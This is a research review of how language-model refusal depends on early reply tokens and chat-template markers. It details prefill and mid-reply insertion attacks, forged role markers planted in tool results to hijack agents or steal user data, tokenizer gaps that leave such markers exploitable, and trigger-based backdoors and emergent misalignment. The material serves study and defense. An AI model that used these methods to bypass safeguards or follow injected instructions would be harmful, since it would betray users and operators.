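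None of this protects a model that people can download, because whoever runs the model also runs the tokenizer and can remove the re-encoding step. Protection would have to come from the model itself, for example by training it on varied splits. *StochasTok* (2025) describes a simple method that works with any tokenizer and randomly splits some tokens into smaller ones during training. Steger and colleagues found that sampling splits more evenly gave better protection against a search. With their method, the model that had fallen to 6.1% on the letter puzzles scored 69.6% under the same kind of attack and lost no accuracy on standard splits. Ghosh and Jyothi found that fine-tuning on varied splits of English text alone also made models less sensitive in other languages.

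These experiments measured whether models answered correctly, and none tested refusal. Training on varied splits could make a model better at understanding oddly split requests without making it more likely to refuse the harmful ones, unless the training examples also include refusals. Geh and colleagues suggest going further and making safety part of pretraining.

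## Behavior that training ties to particular positions and markers

Safety training usually shows a model a harmful request, the markers that open the assistant's turn, and then a refusal that starts with the first word. From such examples, a model can learn to refuse at the start of its reply without learning to refuse anywhere else. If something changes how the reply begins, as a prefill does, the model may comply with a request it would normally refuse.

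### Refusal in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave two chat models 330 harmful instructions and found that nearly all the replies opened with one of a few refusal phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". Pretraining had already taught the model what tends to follow a refusal, so safety training could succeed just by making the opening words more likely.

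To check whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues gave each chat model and its base version the same harmful answers and compared their predictions one token at a time. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which at each position is

D = Σ p_chat(v) · log [p_chat(v) / p_base(v)],

summed over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models make the same prediction and grows as they differ. The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. A few words into a harmful answer, the chat model was predicting the next token much as its base version did. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

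A simplified case shows why training can change only the opening of a reply. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If training lowers the probability of a harmful reply's first token to zero, the whole reply has probability zero, even if every later token would still follow with certainty. The usual training data does not correct this, because people rarely write examples that begin to help with a crime and then refuse. Training by trial and error seldom corrects it either, because a model that has learned to refuse seldom produces a harmful opening, so it is seldom penalized for what would come next.

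A prefill supplies the first tokens of a model's response. Prefilling still weakens refusal in open-weight models. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) gave three of these models a short fixed opening, and the attack success rate on 313 harmful requests rose from 1.9% to 65.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0% to 82.7% for Gemma-4-E4B, and from 0% to 77.3% for Qwen3.5-4B. A hosted service can block prefills, as Anthropic now does for its newer Claude models.

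Qi and colleagues also tried to make refusal deeper. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests with refusals, and half the time they put between 1 and 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. With 5 prefilled tokens, the attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 tokens it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The success rate of an attack that searches for adversarial text to add to the request also fell, from 36.5% to 18.4%, although the new examples contained no such text. The model's win rate on ordinary instructions, measured against an older OpenAI model, dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

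The first tokens also matter in fine-tuning. After six training steps on a set of 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its predictions changed most at the start of the reply. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that kept predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's and constrained later tokens much less. The final attack success rate was 4.6% with the penalty and 88.9% without it. Fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries raised the rate to 23.4% without the penalty; with it, the rate was 3.2% and the summaries were almost as good. This is better evidence that the first tokens affect refusal than the divergence measurements are, because the researchers changed how training treated those tokens and refusal changed as a result.

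Particular words matter less than particular positions. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) identified the 50 tokens whose probability rose most between Qwen2.5-7B and its safety-trained version. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Making these tokens more likely at every step cut the attack success rate on harmful prompts from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for random tokens gave a rate of 35.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety depends strongly on this small set. However, blocking all 50 tokens raised the rate only to 41.5%, so the model usually still replied safely without them.

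### Why later tokens learn little

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, propose that the concentration on early tokens comes from autoregressive consistency, their name for a model's tendency to continue what it has already begun to write. Once a reply opens with "I cannot fulfill", even a base model predicts the rest of the refusal fairly well, so it learns little from training on those later tokens.

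In ordinary fine-tuning, the push on the score of each token in a training example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token. A token with a probability of 0.05 therefore gets a push 95 times as large as a token with a probability of 0.99. Lyu and colleagues assume that beyond some point in the reply, the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε can be arbitrarily small. They prove that the gradient of the model's predictions beyond that point is smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how fast the scores can change with the weights. The result covers both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. It also holds over many training steps, provided the steps are small enough that the weights do not move far in total.

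Real models only partly meet the assumption. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but leveled off at around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues point out that this is high for open-ended text, where many wordings are possible. Still, a token with a probability of 0.5 gets half the maximum push, so the proof describes a tendency and can't account for how steep the drop is in practice. The theory is also compatible with the simpler explanation from Qi and colleagues. Even a model that learned a great deal from the later words of a refusal would learn how to finish refusals, not how to stop in the middle of a harmful answer, because ordinary training data has no examples of that.

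If models tend to continue what they have begun, a harmful passage should be able to redirect a reply at any point. Lyu and colleagues tested this by letting a reply begin as a refusal, inserting a short piece of a harmful answer at a random place, and having the model continue. The attack succeeded more than 75% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it, and as few as 10 inserted tokens could redirect the reply. As with a prefill, the attacker must be able to write inside the assistant's message.

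They then fine-tuned three copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat. One learned from plain refusals, one from refusals that followed 50 tokens of a harmful answer, and one from refusals that followed a harmful insertion. For the last copy, training used whichever of 32 random insertion points the model handled worst. The attack success rates, by length of the harmful text, were:

| Training examples | Insertion, 25 tokens | Insertion, 100 tokens | Prefill, 25 tokens | Prefill, 100 tokens |
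|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Refusals after a harmful insertion | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Training on more refusals of the usual kind left the model highly vulnerable. Training on harmful prefills helped most against prefills, but it was less effective when the prefill was longer than the 50 tokens used in the training examples. Varying the length, as Qi and colleagues did, might have helped. Training on insertions worked well against insertions and about as well as prefill training against prefills, which suggests that training on a wider range of positions makes refusals depend less on position.

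### The fixed text before the reply

Before the model writes its first word, it processes the end of the template. In Llama 3 this is five tokens: the marker that ends the user's message, the marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", the marker that closes the header, and a blank line. These tokens are the same in every conversation, but the model's computation at their positions varies because the computation at each position can use everything before it, including the request.

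In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that refusals depend largely on information gathered in the chat template's tokens, which they call template-anchored safety alignment. They tested six chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families on harmful and harmless requests of matched length. They first examined attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. When a request was harmful, attention in many heads shifted from the request to the template. In one head of Llama-3-8B, the final token attended mainly to the word "tea" in a harmless question and to the word "assistant" after a harmful one.

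To test whether the model used the information it attended to, the researchers ran it on a harmful request, but replaced what its attention heads carried from one region with what the same heads had carried for a harmless request. They measured how far this moved the model toward complying with a linear probe that could tell harmful from harmless requests 98.7% of the time. Swapping the information from the template moved the model much closer to complying, even when the researchers changed only a few heads. Swapping the information from the request itself had much less effect in most models.

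The template tokens come after the request, so by the time the model reaches the last one, they may already hold a summary of whether the request is harmful. Replacing the request's words at that point leaves the summary in place. The experiment therefore shows where the information used in the decision is held, but it doesn't show that template tokens are special, because a similar summary might form in any text that always came just before the reply.

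The researchers then made the same swap while the models were writing their replies, leaving the harmful request unchanged, and the models complied far more often. The method matched or beat three established jailbreaks on many of the models, and it did especially well against two Llama 3 models that had resisted the others. It requires control of a model's internal activations, so it isn't a threat to a hosted service. But successful jailbreaks had a related effect in Llama-3-8B, where they weakened the signs of harmfulness at every template position. After failed jailbreaks, the signal started low but recovered in the middle layers.

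Leong and colleagues also tried to make refusal less dependent on the template. They took the harmfulness probe from the template tokens and applied it to each token of the reply. When the probe detected harmful content, they added the harmfulness signal back into the model's activations, which triggered a refusal. The success rate of PAIR, an attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request, fell from 94.3% to 11.9% on Gemma-2-9b and from 56.6% to 16.2% on Llama-3-8B. The method does not change the model's weights, and Leong and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept that leaves the learned shortcut in place. They do not claim that every safety-trained model has the problem.

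### Putting the header back in the middle of a reply

If refusal is tied to the assistant header, inserting the header again should bring refusal back. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that it often does. The paper's software pauses a reply at regular intervals and adds the header tokens to a temporary copy of the conversation. The model then continues the copy from the position where it learned to refuse, with any harmful text it has already written in its context. If the model begins a refusal within about 20 tokens, the software stops the original reply and returns the refusal. Otherwise, the software discards the copy and the reply continues.

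The approach also works without waiting for the model to write anything. Zhang and colleagues collected about 30,000 harmless and harmful conversations, sampled the model's activations every 25 tokens, and trained a linear probe to tell the two apart. Probes that read the inserted header were right more than 99.5% of the time across several model families, clearly better than probes that read the last word of the reply. The signal at the header became clearer as the reply went on, presumably because a longer harmful answer gives the model more evidence.

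Comparing inserted tokens helps answer the question that the swapping experiments left open. In Llama-3.1-8B, the word "assistant" gave one of the clearest signals, and the other header tokens also did better than a generic token such as a line break. So the signal depends on which token is added at the end. Zhang and colleagues attribute the signal to the repeated use of the header in refusal training. Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one model with different headers and checking whether the signal moved with the header.

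They tested the method with harmful prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. Without a defense, most models' refusal rates on one common set of requests fell from nearly 100% to below 10% after just 25 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 held out better but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. With the header reinserted, it refused more than 95% of the time even after 500. The refusal rates for Gemma-2-9b after a 500-token prefill were:

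| Defense | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Training on refusals after harmful openings | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Reinserted header, model writes a refusal | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Reinserted header, probe reads activations | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

The gap between the last two rows suggests that a model can detect harm without refusing. The gap was wider in DeepSeek's model, which often failed to write a refusal after the header even though the probe detected the harm almost every time. The harm signal also survived fine-tuning better than refusal did. After 50 steps of training on harmless instructions, the refusal rate of a Gemma model with the deeper refusal training fell from 90% to 10% with a 100-token prefill. After 1,000 steps, the probe still detected harm more than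 99% of the time.

The probe needs access to the model's activations, and some harmful text may reach the user before the next check. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can also switch the checks off.

### Restoring refusal from the role token

Yang, Zhao and Li used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's activations into the words they make more likely, to track two groups of words as a model processes a prefill. One group signals refusal ("sorry", "cannot") and the other signals harm ("illegal", "dangerous"). Both signals faded as the prefill grew longer. By the end, the refusal signal had dropped to the level of a harmless conversation, but the harm signal was still above that level. This fits the finding that probes detect harm in replies where the model does not refuse.

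The J-Anchor defense measures how the model has responded to the request at the word "assistant" in the header, just before the prefill begins and before an attacker could influence the reply. The software uses this measurement as a target and raises the refusal signal whenever it falls too far below the target at a later token. If the initial measurement shows little sign of harm or refusal, the software does not intervene.

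The researchers compared J-Anchor with both versions of the reinserted header. In each cell below, the attack success rate with a short prefill comes first, followed by the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that the model refused:

| Defense | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% / 7.6% | 82.7% / 12.0% | 77.3% / 6.0% |
| Reinserted header, written refusal | 1.0% / 40.8% | 0.0% / 37.6% | 0.0% / 48.0% |
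| Reinserted header, probe | 0.3% / 8.4% | 4.8% / 60.4% | 0.0% / 40.8% |
| J-Anchor | 1.0% / 7.6% | 0.0% / 16.0% | 0.3% / 6.4% |

All three defenses stopped nearly every attack, but the reported results differ on harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues had reported that their probe wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the requests in the same benchmark, on Gemma-2-9b. Part of the difference arises because they counted only alarms, while Yang and colleagues counted every refusal, including those the model would have made anyway. The different counting methods can't explain a rise from 12.0% to 60.4%. The probe may transfer poorly to newer models, or Yang and colleagues may have set it up less well than Zhang and colleagues did. Until someone else repeats the comparison, the low false alarm rate is established only for the models Zhang and colleagues tested.

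With 500 prefilled tokens, J-Anchor kept the attack success rate at or below 2.5% on these three models, but the rate was 11.5% on Qwen3-8B. J-Anchor uses the reading at the role token to determine how strongly to refuse each request, and further tests on Qwen3.5-4B support the idea that this reading matters. When the researchers replaced it with one fixed target for every request, attacks still failed, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.4% to 42.0%.

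The evidence that J-Anchor works by restoring refusal is weaker for Gemma. Pushing Gemma's activations in random directions, by the same rule, cut the attack success rate from 82.7% to 0.3%. On the other models, 34.5% to 49.5% of attacks still succeeded after random pushes. Gemma may stop following a harmful prefill after almost any disturbance of this kind.

### Markers that lengthen or skip reasoning

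Training can tie a model's reasoning effort, as well as refusal, to a marker. Reasoning models learn to write out their reasoning, then a marker that ends it, then an answer. Software that controls the output can hold that marker back to extend the reasoning or insert it early to cut the reasoning short.

In 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues lengthened and shortened the reasoning of s1-32B, a Qwen model they had fine-tuned on 1,000 worked solutions. To lengthen it, their software blocked the end-of-reasoning marker when the model was about to produce it, and added the word "Wait" instead. The model then continued, and sometimes found a mistake in its earlier steps. This raised its score on the AIME 2024 math competition from 50% to 57%, which is two more correct answers out of 30. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserted the marker itself, and the model went on to answer.

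Ma and colleagues shortened the reasoning further the same year in "Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking". They filled the thinking section with a short statement that the thinking was finished, so that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 went straight to its solution. With a limit of about 700 tokens, the model scored 51.3% on a set of competition problems this way and 28.9% with its usual reasoning. A limit that tight favors skipping the reasoning, which can use up the tokens before the model reaches an answer. But the result shows that the model could still work through a problem after the marker, in the part of the reply meant for the solution.

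In these experiments the developer's own software places the markers, unlike cases where a user writes text that passes for the model's reasoning. It is less clear how reasoning affects the link between refusal and the header. Yang and colleagues turned thinking off in the Qwen models they tested. Zhang and colleagues tested reasoning models, including gpt-oss, and a short harmful prefill broke down refusal in those models too.

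### Fine-tuned behavior that appears in one format

Fine-tuning can also tie a new behavior to a marker on purpose. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with refusals and another 100 with harmful answers, adding a piece of text, the trigger, to each request in the second group. Afterwards the model gave harmful replies to 7.6% of ordinary harmful requests and to 90.9% of those with the trigger. For a Gemma model the figures were 2.0% and 82.3%. In tests without the trigger, the Gemma model would have seemed about as safe as before fine-tuning, when it gave harmful replies 1.8% of the time.

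The penalty on changes to the first five reply tokens reduced the triggered rate to 10.9% for Llama and 1.9% for Gemma, so even this planted behavior depended heavily on how the reply began. The trigger apparently worked by changing the opening words, which the models then continued, as they already tended to do.

Training can tie a format to behavior much broader than the training examples. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws, gave hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions, about 20% of the time on a selected set. They named this emergent misalignment. When they trained a model to write insecure code only after a trigger, it also gave hostile answers to unrelated questions only when the trigger was present.

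This can also happen without a deliberately planted trigger. In another of their experiments, models were fine-tuned on number sequences, many containing numbers with sinister associations. They gave misaligned answers mainly when a question was formatted like the training prompts. A developer who tests such a model only with ordinary chat questions could miss the problem, so the tests also need questions formatted like the fine-tuning data.

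## Forged role markers: what the special token adds to the text

A web page can contain the same characters that software uses to end a tool message and open a system message. When an agent reads that page, the model may treat the text after those characters as a system instruction. The tokenizer can encode the forged marker as one special token or as several ordinary ones, so researchers can compare the two to measure how much the special token adds to the influence of the marker's text.

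### Attacks on the template

Training teaches a model to expect a chat template, but nothing forces a user to follow it. In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this weakness on eight models of the time with 520 harmful requests. They broke the template by either removing or replacing the role markers, or writing the first words of the assistant's reply, as in a prefill. A separate model judged which replies were harmful.

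Removing all the markers raised the attack success rate from 0% to 50.0% for Llama-3-8B and from 6.3% to 76.9% for GPT-3.5. Llama-3-8B was far less vulnerable with unfamiliar markers than with none, and its rate was only 0.2% when OpenAI's ChatML markers replaced its own. Vicuna, another open model, had high rates in both cases, at 40.4% with no markers and 37.9% with ChatML. Llama-2 has the same vocabulary as Vicuna but reached only 3.3% with ChatML, so the way the tokenizer split the markers can't explain the difference.

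These attacks required control over the whole prompt. The researchers had this control with GPT-3.5 through a Microsoft service that accepted raw ChatML, but they could not remove the markers from prompts to Gemini or Claude. After they trained Vicuna on examples of both attacks, the success rate of a standard prefill fell from 89.4% to 1.9%, but the model's score on a conversation benchmark also fell, from 6.28 to 6.02. Shorter training that mixed in ordinary conversations avoided this drop, but up to a third of the attacks still worked.

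Attackers can reach agents more easily because agents read web pages, emails and files that other people wrote. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) puts forged markers inside tool results. It starts with a standard prompt injection, which tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and do something else, and wraps it in the target model's own system and user markers. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of multi-step agent tasks such as banking and booking travel, the markers raised the average attack success rate across six open models from 5.18% to 32.05%. On InjecAgent, which tests a model's response to a single poisoned tool result, the rate rose from 15.13% to 45.90%.

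The gain varied widely between models. On AgentDojo, gpt-oss-120b went from 0.3% to 51.4%, and Llama 4 from 1.0% to 17.2%. The markers usually had to match the model. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 never followed the plain injection. It followed the injection 57.2% of the time inside its own markers and at most 0.3% of the time inside another model's. But Qwen's markers also worked on some other models, raising the rate for GPT-4o from 9.6% to 31.7%, although OpenAI does not publish that model's template.

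Chang and colleagues also rewrote the markers in Unicode characters that look the same to a person. On AgentDojo this cut the success rate from 54.8% to 17.5% for Qwen3 and from 51.4% to 0.3% for gpt-oss, the same rates as for the plain injection. The special token may be the source of the marker's influence, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the text, because substituting look-alike characters changed both. The researchers also used the models through hosted services, where they could not see which tokens the forged markers had become.

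### Same text, different tokens

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, separated the effect of the special token from that of its text by running open models themselves and choosing the token IDs. The attacker controls only the text of one tool result. The forged passage ends the tool message, opens a system message that contains the attacker's instruction, and then opens a user message. The attack succeeds if the model's next step includes a call to the tool the attacker named.

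They built each test case in four versions:

| Condition | Forged markers | Rest of the tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | Real marker text, as special tokens | Standard tokens |
| Matched | Real marker text, as special tokens | Some words cut into extra tokens |
| Split | Real marker text, as ordinary tokens | Standard tokens |
| Plaintext | Plain labels such as "System:" | Standard tokens |

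The text is identical in the first three. The obvious comparison is between Reserved and Split, but splitting the markers also adds between 7 and 33 tokens to the prompt, and an unusual split of ordinary text can change a model's behavior by itself. Matched controls for this. It keeps the special tokens and cuts up nearby ordinary words until the prompt has exactly as many tokens as the Split version. Zhan and colleagues define the identity gap as

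identity gap = attack success rate (Matched) − attack success rate (Split).

A gap of 20 points would mean that the special tokens make the attack succeed in 20 more cases out of 100, with the same text and number of tokens.

They tested four models on 400 InjecAgent cases of each of two kinds. In the direct harm cases the attacker wants the agent to use a harmful tool, and in the data stealing cases the attacker wants the user's private data. The success rates, in percent, and the gaps, in points, were:

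| Model | Attack | Plaintext | Split | Matched | Reserved | Identity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
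| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |

Matched and Reserved are never more than 1.7 points apart, so the extra tokens made almost no difference. The special tokens made a very large difference on three of the four models.

### Dividing the effect between token and text

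The advantage of a forged template over a plain injection has two parts:

Matched − Plaintext = (Matched − Split) + (Split − Plaintext).

The advantage of forged markers over plain labels such as "System:" is the sum of what the special tokens add when the text stays the same and what the marker's text adds without them. For direct harm on Qwen3-8B, the total advantage is 63 points, of which the special tokens account for 8 and the text for 55. On Llama-3.1-8B, the total is 46 points. The special tokens account for 58 and the text for −12, because the forged markers did worse than plain labels when they were encoded as ordinary tokens.

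The second part is a rough measure, because a plain label differs from a real marker in its words as well as its punctuation. Zhan and colleagues therefore ran a narrower test, capitalizing the first letter inside each split marker, which left its length and number of tokens unchanged. This lowered the success rate by 39 points on Qwen3-8B, so that model was responding to the exact spelling of its own markers. The rate fell by about 10 points on the larger Qwen3-32B, rose by about 3 points on Llama-3.1, and changed little on the other two models.

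The success rate on Llama fell as the forged marker more closely resembled the real one, from 52.0% for plain labels to 46.1% for a similar but invented marker and 40.2% for the real marker in ordinary tokens. On Qwen3-8B, the rate rose across the same three conditions, from 20.4% to 39.6% to 74.7%. Llama may have learned to treat marker-like text in a tool result as suspicious, but the experiment doesn't test this.

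The large gaps largely persisted when Zhan and colleagues changed the test cases, the software that ran the model and the wording of the forged passage. They also moved the extra tokens in Matched next to the marker, to check whether splitting the text at that point was what weakened the attack. Llama's gap shrank to 44 points when the extra tokens came just after the marker, but the other large gaps barely changed.

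Qwen's gap is less stable. In two more samples of 400 direct harm cases, it was 4.9 and 6.9 points, and it was not statistically significant in every run. On all 510 cases in the benchmark, it was 7.1 points and significant in every run. The wording of the forged passage mattered more than the sample. With two other passages built from the same markers, Qwen's gap was −0.3 and 18.8 points, while Llama's was 55 and 62. With the first of these passages, the attack on Qwen succeeded about 94% of the time with either kind of token, so the text alone was enough to make it work.

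### The vector at the marker's position

To find out how much depends on the special token's learned vector, Zhan and colleagues left every token of the forged passage in place and replaced only the vectors at the markers. They ran all 510 direct harm cases on two models:

| Vector at each forged marker | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own | 98.2% | 84.1% |
| Another special token's | 96.1% | 86.9% |
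| The most similar ordinary token's | 98.4% | 78.2% |
| The average of the marker's ordinary tokens | 58.4% | 76.9% |
| None (marker split into ordinary tokens) | 39.8% | 78.2% |

On Llama, a single vector at the right position restores the attack, even if it isn't the marker's own. Two substitutes worked almost as well as the marker's vector: the vector of the token that normally introduces a call to a built-in tool, and the ordinary vector closest to the marker's. Averaging the vectors of the ordinary tokens that spell out the marker recovered only about a third of the loss. A related test split the same marker text in different ways. The splits whose average vector was nearest to the special token's did no better than the farthest splits on Llama, and at most 17 points better on two Qwen models. The special token itself did 18 to 47 points better than the nearest split.

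The Qwen column is harder to interpret because its values differ by at most 10 points, since splitting the markers had weakened the attack only slightly. The other special token again kept the attack at full strength, but the two ordinary replacements did no better than splitting.

Since another special token's vector works too, the model does not seem to need a precise signal that a system message is starting. The special token may only mark the start of a new message, because the model can read the role from the word "system", which still follows as an ordinary token. This explanation fits a further test by Zhan and colleagues, in which changing the forged system message to a forged user message moved the identity gap on Llama and Qwen by less than 3 points. On GLM-4.5, though, the change reduced the direct harm gap from 59 to 34 points, because the user marker worked much better than the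 system marker once both were in ordinary tokens.

These tests don't establish that the model gives the injected instruction a higher rank. The model could be mistaking the instruction for a system or user message, both of which outrank a tool result, or it could simply be following whatever instruction is in the latest message. To separate these explanations, researchers could forge a message in a role with no authority, such as a second tool result, and compare the effect of its special tokens with that of a forged user message. Zhan and colleagues forged a second tool result on four models, and its special tokens added 9 to 20 points. The forged tool result used different markers, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that some of the effect doesn't depend on a higher role.

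### Where the preference comes from

Special tokens have no built-in authority, so the model must learn to respond to them. Zhan and colleagues compared three instruction-tuned models with the base models they came from. Base models don't end their turns reliably, which makes it hard to count successful attacks. The researchers instead supplied the start of a tool call and measured how strongly each model favored the attacker's tool over the user's as the next word. They used logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. The table shows how much the special tokens shifted the scores toward the attacker's tool, compared with the same marker text in ordinary tokens:

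| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

A shift of 0.68 about doubles the odds of the attacker's tool relative to the user's, and a shift of 7.82 multiplies them by about 2,500. All three tuned models favored the special tokens, while none of the base models clearly did and two favored ordinary ones. Zhan and colleagues attribute this difference to the training data. After pretraining, the markers appear as special tokens only where a message really begins or ends, so the model can learn to treat their vectors as a reliable sign of a new message containing instructions.

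The direction of the shift is clear, but its size is a poor guide to how vulnerable a model is. Seed-OSS has the smallest shift of the three tuned models, yet its identity gap in the attack tests is about seven times that of Qwen3-8B. This may be partly because the researchers gave every model the opening of a tool call in Qwen's format, and Seed-OSS uses a different one.

Training can also tie a special token's effect to one position. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a version of Qwen 2.5-14B that refuses multiple-choice questions about biological threats unless software puts a particular special token at the start of its reply. The model still refused 88.8% of the time when the token appeared in the user's message, and 97.3% of the time when only the token's text appeared there, split into ordinary tokens. By contrast, the role markers in Zhan and colleagues' tests worked inside a tool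 result.

### Reasoning can replace the special token

Qwen3-8B's identity gap was small mostly because the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues switched the reasoning off, the direct harm attack worked 85.5% of the time in the Matched condition, slightly more often than before, but its success rate in the Split condition fell from 74.7% to 35.7%. The gap grew from about 9 points to 50, close to the gaps for the other models. For data stealing, the gap grew from almost nothing to 26 points.

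With the special token, the model followed the forged instruction whether or not it reasoned first. Without the token, the model had to infer from the text that a new message had begun, which it did much more often when it could reason. Reasoning therefore made the agent easier to attack in this case.

Without reasoning, the share of Split replies that contained no tool call rose from 25% to 64%. The model often did neither the attacker's task nor the user's, so the fall in successful attacks does not mean that it recognized the injection.

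The pattern was weaker on Qwen3-32B, where the gap widened from 18 to 35 points. On GLM-4.5 the gap moved by only 2 to 4 points, since few attacks without special tokens had succeeded even with reasoning on. The pattern was the same in relative terms, as switching off reasoning removed at least 60% of GLM's successful attacks in the conditions without special tokens and at most 16% in the conditions with them.

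### Why an earlier test found no effect

Seven months before this study, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) made almost the same comparison on Qwen3-8B in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* and reached the opposite conclusion. Splitting each forged marker into single characters lowered the probability that the model would call the attacker's tool only from 100.00% to 99.99%, while removing the angle brackets from the markers lowered it to 0.05%. They concluded that the attack depends on text that looks like a tag, not on particular special tokens.

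When Zhan and colleagues split the markers into single characters, attack success on Qwen3-8B fell by 54 points. They then took the same kind of probability measurement as Deng and colleagues on their own data, also using only cases where the forged template worked and the plain injection failed. The probability fell only from 99.998% to 99.860% on Qwen3-8B, but from 95.5% to 55.7% on Llama-3.1.

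The measure had reached its ceiling on Qwen. If a model gives the attacker's tool a probability above 99% in every case, that probability can stay almost unchanged even after a large loss of influence. In Zhan and colleagues' version, the measurement also starts after a tool call has begun, so it misses cases where the model would have made no call. Both the loss of influence and the missing calls show up in a count of completed attacks.

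Deng and colleagues were still partly right about Qwen3-8B, the model they studied. With ordinary splitting and reasoning on, the text of the markers produces most of their effect on that model. The conclusion does not hold for the other three models, and choosing Qwen would have hidden much of the special token's effect even with a better measure.

### Smaller gaps in complete tasks

InjecAgent counts an attack as successful as soon as the model calls the wrong tool, whereas AgentDojo requires the agent to carry out the attacker's whole task, which may take several correct steps. On 409 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task, the identity gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 points for Qwen3-32B. A second set of tests covered banking, Slack and travel tasks and added the models Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS. The gap ranged from 3.5 to 25.5 points across all ten combinations of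 model and task area, and was statistically significant in every run for six of them.

The gaps are smaller partly because fewer attacks succeed at all. Llama did only the banking tasks in this test, and attacks on it succeeded 19.1% of the time in the Matched condition and 6.7% in the Split condition. This gap is 12 points, compared with 58 in the single-step test. But removing the special tokens cut successful attacks by about two-thirds in the banking tasks and about three-fifths in the single-step test, so in relative terms the tokens mattered about as much in both.

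For Qwen3-8B, splitting the markers removed about a fifth of successful attacks in banking and Slack, and more than four-fifths in travel, where the attack success rate fell from 30.2% to 4.7%. A developer can't assume that a small effect on one benchmark means a small effect in every application.

### Encoding special tokens as ordinary text

The standard defense is to encode any marker in untrusted content as ordinary text, which puts the system in the Split condition. The Hugging Face option that does this isn't always on. Zhan and colleagues found that vLLM, a common program for running open models, turned the text of all six markers they tested into real special tokens, in both user messages and tool results.

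The option applies only to tokens that a model's configuration file declares special. Many models have other single-token markers without this label, such as those that open and close a tool result. The option leaves them untouched and gives no warning. Among the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, Zhan and colleagues found 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of them, covering 255 models, an attacker could still insert at least one tool or reasoning marker as a single token. This group includes Qwen3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Llama-3.1 or gpt-oss.

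This leaves tool results open to attack, and they are the channel that matters most for agents because they can contain text from strangers. But the remaining attack, a forged second tool result that uses only these uncovered markers, succeeded 18 to 51 points less often than a forged system message.

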